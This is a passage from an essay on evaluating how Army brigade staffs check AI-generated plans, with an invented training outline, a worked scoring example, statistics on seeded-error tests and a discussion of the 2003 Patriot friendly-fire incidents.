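The Army Research Institute worked on how to observe such things in the 1990s. In *Development of the COBRAS III Performance Objectives*, Jenkins, Graves and colleagues (1999) noted that Army manuals gave staff officers responsibilities without specifying how they should work together to meet them. They wrote 15 performance objectives for brigade and battalion staffs, such as managing information and planning reconnaissance. Each came with an observer's guide that suggested one way of doing the job, without requiring it, and questions for the review afterward.

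For information management, the guide tells observers to pick specific pieces of information and follow each from receipt to final disposition. In its example, a radio operator records a unit's new location and a sergeant marks the report as routine. The battle captain then realizes the unit can't carry out its next task from there. The executive officer, who runs the staff, gathers a few officers to work out a change, the commander approves it, and a new order goes out. An evaluator could follow a seeded error through a headquarters the same way.

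Some of the objectives also measure success by whether information reaches the people who need it. For air defense, the troops at risk must receive a warning three minutes before they can see the aircraft, so a staff that sends the warning on time but to the wrong unit fails. Likewise, an evaluator should score both whether an analyst reported a doubt and whether the commander knew about it.

### The outline

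The outline below is an invented example that no Army proponent has approved. The requirement that a unit rated T pass every critical measure and 80% of the leader measures comes from the Army National Guard's pamphlet, but the other numbers are illustrative. In practice, the outline's critical lines would matter more as part of the outline for an existing mission-essential task, but they are easier to examine on their own.

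**Title:** Evaluate AI-Generated Courses of Action – Brigade Staff

**Conditions:**

> Division has ordered the brigade to seize a river crossing. The brigade's AI planning tool has produced four courses of action. The commander, the executive officer and the operations, intelligence, fires, engineer and supply sections are in the command post. The decision brief starts in three hours, and the staff changes shifts once before then. The sections have the staff's request to the tool, the tool's version number, a list of its known limits, the division order, maps, movement tables and their own latest reports. An enemy force is active. The courses of action may contain errors. The special conditions are that (1) the tool receives no new data in the last two hours and (2) the tool is unavailable.

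**Standard:**

> Before the commander decides, the staff checks every critical claim against an independent source or labels it unchecked. No section treats an unchecked critical claim as fact. The staff corrects the errors it finds, and the commander knows which critical claims remain unchecked or in doubt.

The evaluation includes a shift change because information is easily lost during one. Jenkins and colleagues advise observers to look for items still in progress at the handover and find out what happened to them. The special conditions have a precedent in the U.S. Army's manual FM 7-0, which describes an invented exercise for artillery platoons. As the platoons improve, evaluators remove the platoon leader, cut off digital fire control so that the soldiers must calculate by hand, and add enemy artillery fire.

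The plus signs (critical) and asterisks (leader) are on the numbered lines instead of on sub-steps, to keep the example short.

| Line | Symbol | Performance measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | * | The executive officer named a person to check each critical claim, and a replacement for the next shift |
| 2 | | The plans officer compared the request to the tool with the commander's guidance and corrected any difference |
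| 3 | + | The staff compared each critical claim with an independent source and recorded both values, or labeled the claim unchecked |
| 4 | + | No section used an unchecked critical claim as a fact in its own product |
| 5 | | The staff corrected at least 8 of 10 seeded errors before the decision brief |
| 6 | | The staff wrongly changed or rejected no more than one of six sound but unusual items |
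| 7 | * | The operations officer made sure that every affected section applied each correction within ten minutes |
| 8 | | Anyone who couldn't settle a conflict between the tool and another source reported it within two minutes, with the checks so far and their own advice |
| 9 | * | The officer who received the report settled it, ordered another check or passed it up within five minutes, and gave a reason |
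| 10 | +* | The executive officer told the commander before the decision which critical claims remained unchecked or in doubt |
| 11 | * | The commander recorded a decision and a sound reason for it |
| 12 | | The incoming shift could name every open doubt within ten minutes of taking over |

An evaluator can't score lines 4, 7, 10 and 12 by watching one person, because each depends on something getting from one part of the headquarters to another. Lines 5 and 6 form a pair, like the hit rate and the false-override rate.

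A staff must meet every criterion in a column of the evaluation matrix below to earn that column's rating. A staff that doesn't qualify for a P is rated U.

| Criterion | Trained (T) | Practiced (P) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Active enemy, shift change, and no new data for the last two hours | Active enemy |
| External evaluation | Yes | Not required |
| Leaders present | 85% | 75% |
| Staff present | 80% | 75% |
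| All measures marked GO | At least 10 of 12 | At least 8 of 12 |
| Leader measures marked GO | At least 4 of 5 | At least 3 of 5 |
| Critical measures marked GO | 3 of 3 | At least 2 of 3 |

This example adds a rule that Army outlines don't seem to have. If no evaluator saw whether the staff met a critical measure, the staff can't be rated T until it has done that part again. Without this rule, a staff could fail a critical measure unobserved, receive an N/A for it, and still be rated T.

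### Two brigades in the same exercise

Two invented brigades go through the exercise under the full conditions, with external evaluators and enough people present. The four courses of action contain about 100 checkable claims, 12 of them critical. The designers have planted ten errors, including a listed capacity of 70 tons for the bridge, which can carry only 40. The engineer section has a reconnaissance report from the previous evening with the correct figure.

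| Line | 1st Brigade | 2nd Brigade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 * | GO: list of names on the wall | GO: list in the shared log |
| 2 | GO: request matched the guidance | GO: changed "fastest" to "fewest casualties" and ran the tool again |
| 3 + | GO: recorded both values for all 12 claims | GO: recorded both values for 11 claims and labeled the bridge unchecked |
| 4 + | GO: no unchecked critical claims left to copy | **NO GO:** supply and fires copied the 70 tons without the label |
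| 5 | GO: corrected 8, missed two minor errors | GO: corrected 9, missed the bridge |
| 6 | **NO GO:** rejected two sound routes | GO: changed none |
| 7 * | GO: slowest correction took eight minutes | GO: slowest took six minutes |
| 8 | GO: three reports, all complete | GO: four reports, all complete |
| 9 * | GO: answered all three | GO: answered all four |
| 10 +* | GO: reported one doubt about enemy strength | GO: reported that the bridge was unchecked |
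| 11 * | **NO GO:** "It had the highest score" | GO: gave a reason based on enemy positions and fuel |
| 12 | GO: named the open doubt | GO: named the bridge |
| All measures | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Leader measures | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Critical measures | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| **Rating** | **T** | **P** |

If 2nd Brigade runs the tool again, as it did on line 2, the designers need to have ready a second set of plans with the same errors. Otherwise the new output could contain different errors, and the answer key would no longer match it.

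### Is the rating fair?

2nd Brigade has reason to complain, because it caught more errors than 1st Brigade, earned more GOs and left every sound item alone. It also warned its commander about the bridge. The commander still chose the northern crossing but ordered the engineers to confirm the limit before any tank moved. They found the right figure in their own report, and no tank in the exercise drove onto a weak bridge.

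The case for the P is that the unlabeled figure had already caused some problems. At the brief, the supply officer told the commander that the bridge could carry 70 tons, minutes after the executive officer had listed it as unchecked. Fuel trucks already on their way to the northern site had to turn around. Copying like this also weakens later checks, because an officer on the next shift might mistake the supply section's matching figure for independent confirmation.

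A rule that allows no mistakes is harder to meet the more claims it covers. A staff that handles any one claim properly 99% of the time would mishandle at least one of 12 critical claims in about 11% of exercises (1 − 0.99¹²). If line 4 applied to all 100 claims, the same staff would mishandle at least one in about 63% of exercises. The rule is therefore defensible only if the list of critical claims is short, and designers should resist adding to it.

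On balance, the P is a fair guide to what 2nd Brigade should train next, because it identifies a real weakness that could matter more on a busier night. It is a much less fair comparison between the brigades. According to the U.S. Army's notice of its 2025 circular on outlines, evaluators can use an outline to identify the step on which a unit needs more training. Anyone who reports the rating should therefore include the failed line, as in "P, unchecked figure copied between sections", because this is far more useful to the next trainer than a P alone.

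2nd Brigade's commander could also ask the division commander about raising the rating to T. It would be better to run a shorter exercise with new figures and see whether the sections keep the labels, since a higher rating wouldn't fix the way they copy from each other.

1st Brigade's T is arguably the bigger problem. Its commander picked a plan because the tool gave it the highest score, and the brigade still got a T under the 80% rule for leader measures. Making line 11 critical would prevent this, but the rating would then depend on the mark evaluators are least sure of. They are more likely to disagree about whether a reason is sound than about whether a label is missing.

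### How much ten errors can show

Line 5 requires a staff to catch eight of ten seeded errors, but a staff can do better or worse than usual on a given night. Suppose a staff catches each error with probability p, and that catching one has no effect on the chance of catching another. Its chance of passing is then the sum of its chances of catching exactly eight, nine and ten errors:

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

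For a staff that catches 60% of errors in the long run, this is 12.1% + 4.0% + 0.6%, or about 17%. The table compares this weak staff with a strong one that catches 90%.

| Requirement | Weak staff (60%) passes | Strong staff (90%) fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 errors | 22% | 27% |
| 8 of 10 errors | 17% | 7% |
| 24 of 30 errors | 2% | 3% |

A test with three errors is very poor because it fails more than a quarter of strong staffs and passes more than a fifth of weak ones, even though "catch every error" sounds like a strict standard. A test with ten errors is clearly better, but it still gives only a rough estimate of how good a staff is. If a staff catches exactly eight, the usual 95% confidence interval for its long-run catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

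These figures are probably too optimistic because they assume that the staff catches each error independently. Errors often have a common cause, and an officer who discovers that one database is out of date will check everything that came from it. Suppose the ten errors form five pairs and the staff always catches both errors in a pair or neither. The weak staff then passes about 34% of the time, twice as often as before, and the strong staff fails about 8% of the time. Because errors with a shared cause provide fewer independent tests, designers should draw the errors from different sources and spread them across sections.

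Repeating the exercise can make it worse or better at identifying a weak staff, depending on how evaluators count the results. A weak staff that may retry with new errors until it passes has about a 42% chance of passing within three attempts. If evaluators instead combine the three attempts and require the staff to catch at least 24 of the 30 errors, that chance falls to 2%. For line 5, evaluators should therefore use the total from all attempts, rather than the result of the last one.

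Many staffs don't have time to collect 30 errors. The Joint Multinational Readiness Center, an Army training center in Germany, acknowledges that brigades have limited time at their home stations to train as a whole staff. The exercise that Jenkins and colleagues describe took six training days for three missions, not counting setup. A headquarters can collect some of the errors in short sessions with one or two staff sections, a format the same research program also developed. These sessions can add data for line 5, but they can't replace the full exercise for lines 4, 7, 10 and 12.

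### What evaluators need

The evaluators need an answer key that covers where an error starts and how it could spread. The entry for the bridge would include the true limit of 40 tons, the engineer report that gives it, the sections likely to copy the wrong figure, and the acceptable corrections, such as using another route or sending only lighter vehicles across. An evaluator in the supply section would then know to look for "70 tons" in the fuel plan.

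They also need logs of who opened, copied and changed which figures, and when. The clocks have to match, because a six-minute difference between two systems could make a five-minute correction appear to take eleven minutes and be scored NO GO on line 7. Logs don't record conversations at the map table, so the exercise also needs roughly one evaluator for each section and another to stay with the commander, who may hear about a doubt in a corridor.

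Even that many evaluators can't see everything. The observer in the 1999 guide had to split time among several command posts, which is one reason for following selected items. Jenkins and colleagues advise observers to read the scripted messages beforehand with the people running the exercise, but warn that most of the traffic they need to watch is unscripted. A brigade observer should also coordinate with the battalion observer on messages that both headquarters must act on. In the bridge example, someone should check whether a battalion has already received the 70-ton figure.

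Knowing the tool may be the hardest requirement for an evaluator to meet. Under FM 7-0, the chief evaluator must be at least the same rank as the commander of the evaluated unit, which usually means a colonel for a brigade. The commander two levels up is responsible for training and certifying the evaluators. Semper Admin's *Admin Training Sustainment*, a guide for Marine Corps administrators, says an evaluator must have accomplished at least the level of the event being evaluated. Few colonels will have checked AI-generated plans under a time limit. Until more have, a colonel who understands brigade operations could work with a more junior officer who knows how the tool fails. The two should go through the exercise themselves first, without the answer key.

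### Whether two evaluators would give the same marks

Small disagreements between evaluators can change a rating. An evaluator who marks each line correctly 95% of the time has a 54% chance of marking all 12 correctly. The same evaluator has about a 14% chance of marking at least one of the three critical lines wrong, and one such error is enough to turn a T into a P.

The Army's evaluation package for helicopter crews includes written descriptions of a 1, a 4 and a 7 on its seven-point scale. Evaluators of a brigade staff could use similar descriptions of a GO and a NO GO for each line of the outline. They would probably still disagree more than evaluators of a helicopter crew, who work in one small space, because nobody can see a whole command post at once.

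Army research on staffs helps more with writing measures than with showing that observers agree when they score them. When one active-duty brigade tried the 1999 objectives, its commander said the benefits for reconnaissance planning alone justified the cost of the exercise, and the senior observer said he knew of nothing "comparable or as good". These are opinions about usefulness, and two observers who like a guide can still mark the same staff differently.

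Some participants also preferred the objectives to traditional reviews in which an observer works through a checklist, because the objectives let them examine and improve their own procedures. A 12-line outline could lead to the same kind of checklist review. To avoid this, evaluators could use the lines to calculate the rating and then ask open questions in the after-action review, such as how the supply section came to believe that the bridge could carry 70 tons.

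*Assessment Tools for Basic Army Noncommissioned Officer Training* (Sidman, Riccio and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to write measures that observers can use. Experts first agree on behaviors that an observer could see. In interviews of two to three hours each, they then describe what good and poor performance look like. Finally, the group reviews every measure, asking whether an observer would get a chance to see the behavior and how many levels of performance they could reliably tell apart. Line 12 would fail this review as written, because nobody can see whether the new shift knows about the bridge. An evaluator would have to ask the shift, "What is still in doubt?"

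The researchers applied this method to troop leading procedures, among other subjects, and the instructors found the results acceptable. But the course changed its teaching approach during the research, and the instructors used the measures mainly as teaching aids. AI tools change faster than Army courses, so measures of how a staff uses them should describe what the staff does rather than the buttons and screens of a particular version.

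Before a live exercise, evaluators could practice by separately marking a recording of another staff. The share of lines on which they agree can be misleading if the staff does nearly everything well. Suppose two evaluators each mark GO on 90% of lines. Even if they handed out those marks at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

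κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two evaluators actually agree on 85% of lines, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. So the recording should contain plenty of failures, including borderline ones. For example, a supply officer might write "70 tons (engineers to confirm?)" in the fuel plan. Some evaluators will accept the question mark as a label and others won't. It is better to settle that disagreement before a brigade's rating depends on it.

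## Whether passing the outline shows good judgment

In the invented exercise, 1st Brigade earned a T even though its commander picked a plan because the tool gave it the highest score. Anyone who reads that T as a sign of good judgment is relying on an argument with four steps:

1. People with good judgment behave in certain ways when they use AI. They check the claims that matter, override bad recommendations and pass on doubts they can't settle.
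2. The outline records this behavior accurately.
3. A staff that behaves this way in an exercise therefore has good judgment.
4. The staff will show the same judgment in war.

Good judgment usually leads people to check and speak up, although some experienced officers are right without being able to explain why. Evaluators may mark the same staff differently, so the outline may not record this behavior accurately. Inferring good judgment from the behavior is harder to defend, since a staff may check every claim because it understands the risk, or because it is following a poster while an evaluator watches.

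A pass is therefore only evidence of good judgment, and that evidence is weaker the more often weak staffs also pass. In the earlier calculation for ten seeded errors, a staff that catches 90% of errors in the long run passed 93% of the time, and one that catches 60% passed 17% of the time. If half of all staffs are strong, then 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.17), or about 85%, of those that pass are strong. But if weak staffs learn the pattern of the exercise and start passing 80% of the time, that figure drops to 54%, barely above the 50% the commander would have assumed without the test.

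A fail is more informative in the original example, since about 92% of the staffs that fail are weak. But "strong" here only means good at catching errors like the ones the designers planted.

### The Patriot crews who did what they were trained to do

People can learn to perform the behavior in an outline by rote, without exercising judgment. The usual example is the US Army's Patriot, a missile system that shoots down aircraft and other missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

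On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's equipment sent the jet an electronic friend-or-foe query and got no reply, probably because the jet's transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew fired in self-defense.

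The British inquiry described the Patriot crew as "fully trained" and found that it had followed the rules of engagement. It also found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and studied the incidents for the Army, thinks the way crews qualified was a large part of the problem. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army assessed crews on "rote procedural outcomes", and how readiness came to mean, in practice, success in drills. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes a classified Army board of inquiry that criticized the "rote drills" and called the crews "trained to such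 a limited standard". Hawley adds that evaluations based on routine drills led crews, and commanders at all levels, to believe the crews were ready for combat.

The official inquiries support Hawley on training but also blame other factors. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, one of which was firing doctrine and training. Others included the jet's faulty transponder and the battery's isolation, since its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also found that operators had been trained to trust the software, but it faulted the identification system and the poor links between air defense units as well. The two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down account for about 0.005% of the roughly 41,000 sorties coalition aircraft flew during the campaign, but 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements.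 The other nine engagements were against enemy missiles.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot incidents to argue that flawed acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. It also discusses the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. A brigade staff may likewise fail the outline because of a faulty tool rather than poor judgment.

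The Patriot crew may not even have judged badly, given what it could see. The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, but Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. With a minute, the crew might have radioed the neighboring battery that relayed its messages. If Hawley is right, it could have done very little, and the important decisions were those other people had already made about doctrine and software. The incident does show that a crew could qualify without anyone finding out whether it would ever doubt the system.

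### Whether surprises solve the problem

The best reply is that a ritual works only when people know what is coming. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot training to include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", and the Army has since done some of this. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) reports observations of a team that certifies Patriot units before overseas missions. Units fought three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. The people running the simulation added unfamiliar but plausible situations at short notice, sometimes in response to what crews had just said over the radio. For the Army's standard gunnery certifications, by contrast, crews often repeated the same drill until they got it right.

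A crew that has only memorized steps should do worse in the simulated battles than in the drills, so passing the battles is better evidence of judgment. But a simulated battle loses this advantage once its surprises are added to training, because crews can then memorize the responses. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when operators faced something they hadn't trained for.

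Evaluators should therefore report new types of error separately from types the staff has practiced. Suppose an exercise contains ten seeded errors, eight of familiar types and two of new types, and two brigades each catch eight. One brigade misses two familiar errors, and the other misses both new ones. They get the same mark on line 5 of the outline, but the second result is more worrying because an enemy or a software update is likely to produce errors that nobody has practiced. Evaluators would need to total the results for new errors over several exercises.

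A three-hour exercise also can't reproduce the boredom of real operations. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the Patriot operator's problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A commander could make the test more realistic by having someone plant a single error during an ordinary week of training, without telling the staff which week.

### When good judgment means leaving the procedure

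A staff can also fail the outline because its judgment is good. Procedures fit the situations their writers anticipated, and an experienced officer sometimes sees that the current situation is different and departs from the procedure.

The second Patriot shootdown shows both the value and the danger of changing a procedure. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode and identify targets, but it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave people time for a second look. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired and shot down a US Navy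 F/A-18, killing the pilot.

Putting the launchers on standby was reasonable, and an evaluator using a checklist based on the old procedure might have marked it as a failure. But the change gave the word "ready" a new and lethal meaning, which the tactical director either didn't know or forgot under pressure.

Armies have argued for years about whether training by task leaves enough room for this kind of thinking. Supporters of outcomes-based training start with the results they want, including qualities such as initiative and judgment, and let instructors choose the method. The Marine Corps Association's *Warning to TECOM* compares this to mission orders, in which a commander sets the goal and leaves the means to subordinates. Instructors are then responsible for the results. Riccio (2010), in *Grounded Theory for Values-Based Training & Education*, says the approach appealed to the operational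 Army partly because of abundant information and rapidly changing environments. Both conditions apply at least as much to a headquarters that uses AI.

The evidence that outcomes-based training works better is thin. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Payoff Worth Effort*, an instructor who used it with captains, new infantry soldiers and West Point cadets reports that it "clearly produces better training outcomes". The U.S. Army's *New training method produces better marksmen* describes a sergeant who had barely qualified with a rifle for nine years but, after outcomes-based instruction, outshot all but one of his 19 classmates in a 300-meter contest. Neither account compares similar soldiers trained each way for the same number of hours, so the gains may have come from good instructors or extra practice. Rifle hits are also much easier to count than good decisions about a river crossing.

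Trainers don't have to choose between the two approaches, because a standard can cover steps, results and reasons. Take the bridge that the AI tool wrongly listed at 70 tons:

| What the standard scores | Sample line | An engineer who skips the report but phones a unit that measured the bridge this morning |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Opened the engineer reconnaissance report | NO GO |
| Result | Sent no vehicle over a bridge that couldn't carry it | GO |
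| Reason | Could give independent evidence for the weight limit | GO |

An officer who found a better source would fail the line about opening the report. A staff can pass the result line by luck. The reason line is the best of the three here, and it is similar to line 3 of the sample outline, which requires an independent source without naming one.

The outline could also include a rule for departures. An officer could skip a step and still get a GO by telling everyone affected and explaining, based on the facts at the time, why skipping it served the task's purpose better. If enemy artillery will hit the command post in five minutes, the executive officer can reasonably stop the checks and move the staff. Any unchecked claim would still need its "unchecked" label. Under this rule, the commanders who put the Patriot launchers on standby would have had to make sure every crew and director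 knew what "ready" would now do.

An officer who acts on instinct and turns out to be right would still get a NO GO, as with the preference for a more northern crossing.

### Whether the standard would become a legal minimum

The United States has deliberately kept the meaning of "appropriate" flexible, and a written standard would fix part of that meaning. Staffs might then do only what the outline requires, and lawyers might treat the outline as defining how much care is enough.

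Leaving a term undefined doesn't prevent a low minimum, though. Hawley notes that air defense systems operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. Officials confidently said they met it even when this meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". A written standard at least gives critics something specific to call inadequate. Proponents can also keep some of the flexibility by writing different outlines for different missions and levels of command.

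A T wouldn't fulfill a commander's legal duties. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Britain and Australia are parties to it. The United States isn't, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. What is feasible depends on the particular attack. If a commander knows that the only image of a building is a year old and that a drone is available to take another, the T the staff earned last month wouldn't justify failing to send the drone.

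A bad rating could matter more than a good one because it puts the commander on notice. Suppose an outline records that the fires section copied unchecked figures, and the commander lets the same section prepare strikes the next week with no extra check. If a strike goes wrong, an investigator could use the outline to show that the commander knew about the weakness. That wouldn't by itself prove anyone broke the law. An honest mistake by a staff isn't a war crime, and the commander may have had a good reason to accept the risk. But the commander would find it harder to claim ignorance, especially if they had raised the rating from P to T and initialed the change.

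The Patriot case suggests that following one's training offers limited protection from blame. After the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the missile launched. A reprimand is an administrative penalty, not a criminal conviction. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The pilot's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, said he did not hold the crews responsible, according to a 2004 news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

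The more immediate danger is that legal worries will distort the ratings. If a NO GO could be used in an investigation, evaluators will hesitate to give one, and commanders will prefer easy exercises. The Army could add a sentence to the outline saying that it is a training standard and doesn't define anyone's legal duty. A court might not follow that sentence, but evaluators would at least know what the marks are for.

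### What other assessments would add

Several other methods could catch things that a checklist misses:

| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Situational judgment test | Choices across many different situations in a short time | Choosing the right answer on paper costs nothing |
| Scored explanation | The reason for a decision | People can write a good reason afterward |
| After-action interview | What people noticed, considered and dismissed | Memory is unreliable |
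| Commander's assessment | Performance over months, including quiet periods | The commander may share the staff's blind spots |

In a situational judgment test, officers read about a problem and choose what they would do. For example, an officer might read that an AI tool has nominated a building as a target, the newest image is nine hours old and the aircraft must leave in ten minutes, and then rank four responses. An officer could answer 40 such questions in the time it takes a brigade to set up one exercise, so the test can cover far more situations than an exercise could. But the officer learns from the question that the image is old, while in a headquarters the hard part is often noticing this without help.

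Employers and medical schools already use these tests for selection, and in 2021 the Air Force added them to its promotion exam for noncommissioned officers. *Boosting soldier ingenuity the focus of new Army-commissioned study* (Seck, 2026) reports that the University of Texas at Arlington has begun a two-year study for the Army on using the tests in training. The lead researcher, Michelle Martín-Raugh, said that "we don't know as much about how well they work for training" as for hiring. The study will also compare how soldiers handle problems alone and in groups with different degrees of cooperation and conflict, which is relevant to whole staffs. Results are unlikely before late 2027.

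Graves and colleagues built something similar for Patriot crews. Their computer modules take users through an invented air defense mission, stop at events that require a decision, and score the choices. Although the modules don't simulate the classified parts of the system, soldiers found them engaging. Soldiers rated their own skills significantly higher after training in six of 11 areas. This is encouraging, though people who have just finished a course they liked may overrate what they learned.

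The sample outline already includes scored explanations, in line 11. An evaluator can make them harder to fake by asking what evidence would have changed the officer's mind. If the officer says, "A report that the road is unpaved," the next exercise can include such a report. An officer who ignores it probably gave the reason for show. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also recommend routinely contesting a commander's reasoning through red-teaming, in which colleagues look for its faults. This would test whether the explanation withstands objections.

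An interview after the exercise can reveal judgment that the log didn't record, such as the plans officer's reason for dismissing a route that the tool left out. Since people sometimes remember checks they didn't make, the interviewer should use the log to ask about particular moments.

A commander sees how the staff behaves when no evaluator is present, which none of the other methods can show. But the Patriot commanders had also watched their crews for a long time, and many shared the crews' faith in the system. If a headquarters can add only one method to the outline, the interview is probably the best choice. It takes perhaps ten minutes per officer and can uncover a good or bad reason behind any of the marks.

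### Whether the training lasts and carries over to new tools

Even a staff that earned its T through good judgment may later lose that judgment. An Army briefing on the 2003 incidents, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. As a result, some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied". A staff might lose skills in the same way if it spent a year checking AI-generated plans and never checked a target nomination.

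Using the tool may weaken the skill. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop judgment by exercising it, and that repeated deference to AI gradually replaces it with compliance. If they are right, a staff could pass in January, use the tool every day and be worse at questioning it by June. They base this on military theory rather than measurement, but it fits Hawley's observation that operators lose basic skills as they get less hands-on practice. He doubts that simulators fully solve this, because it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which people most need to step in. The Army makes the problem worse by moving Patriot operators to other jobs before they become truly proficient.

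The evidence on new versions of a tool is also discouraging. In 2005 and 2006, a Patriot unit trained for a test of new software that was meant to fix many of the problems from Iraq. According to Hawley, the unit completed its training events, but individuals and crews didn't meet their performance objectives. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft remained far too common in the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that using the software required more of operators than the existing training standard did. The test shows that qualification on the old version was not enough for the new one, but because the training was poor, it can't show whether good training would have carried over.

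Some of what a staff learns about AI should carry over to new versions and tools better than the rest. Knowing that one tool underestimates travel times on unpaved roads is useless, or even misleading, once an update fixes the problem. But the habit of tracing a claim to a dated report should work with any tool. It would be sensible for a T rating to lapse after a major software change until the staff passes a short retest with errors that the new version makes.

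The Army could measure how much carries over by testing staffs right after training and again six months later, with new errors each time. In the second test, half of the staffs would use the familiar tool and half would use a tool they had never seen. A decline in both halves would suggest forgetting, and an extra decline in the second half would suggest poor transfer. To distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 70% reliably, researchers would need about 290 seeded errors in each half, or 29 brigade staffs with ten errors each. That is too many brigades to be practical, so the study would probably have to use individual officers or small staff sections, and would reveal less about how people across a whole headquarters pass on their doubts.
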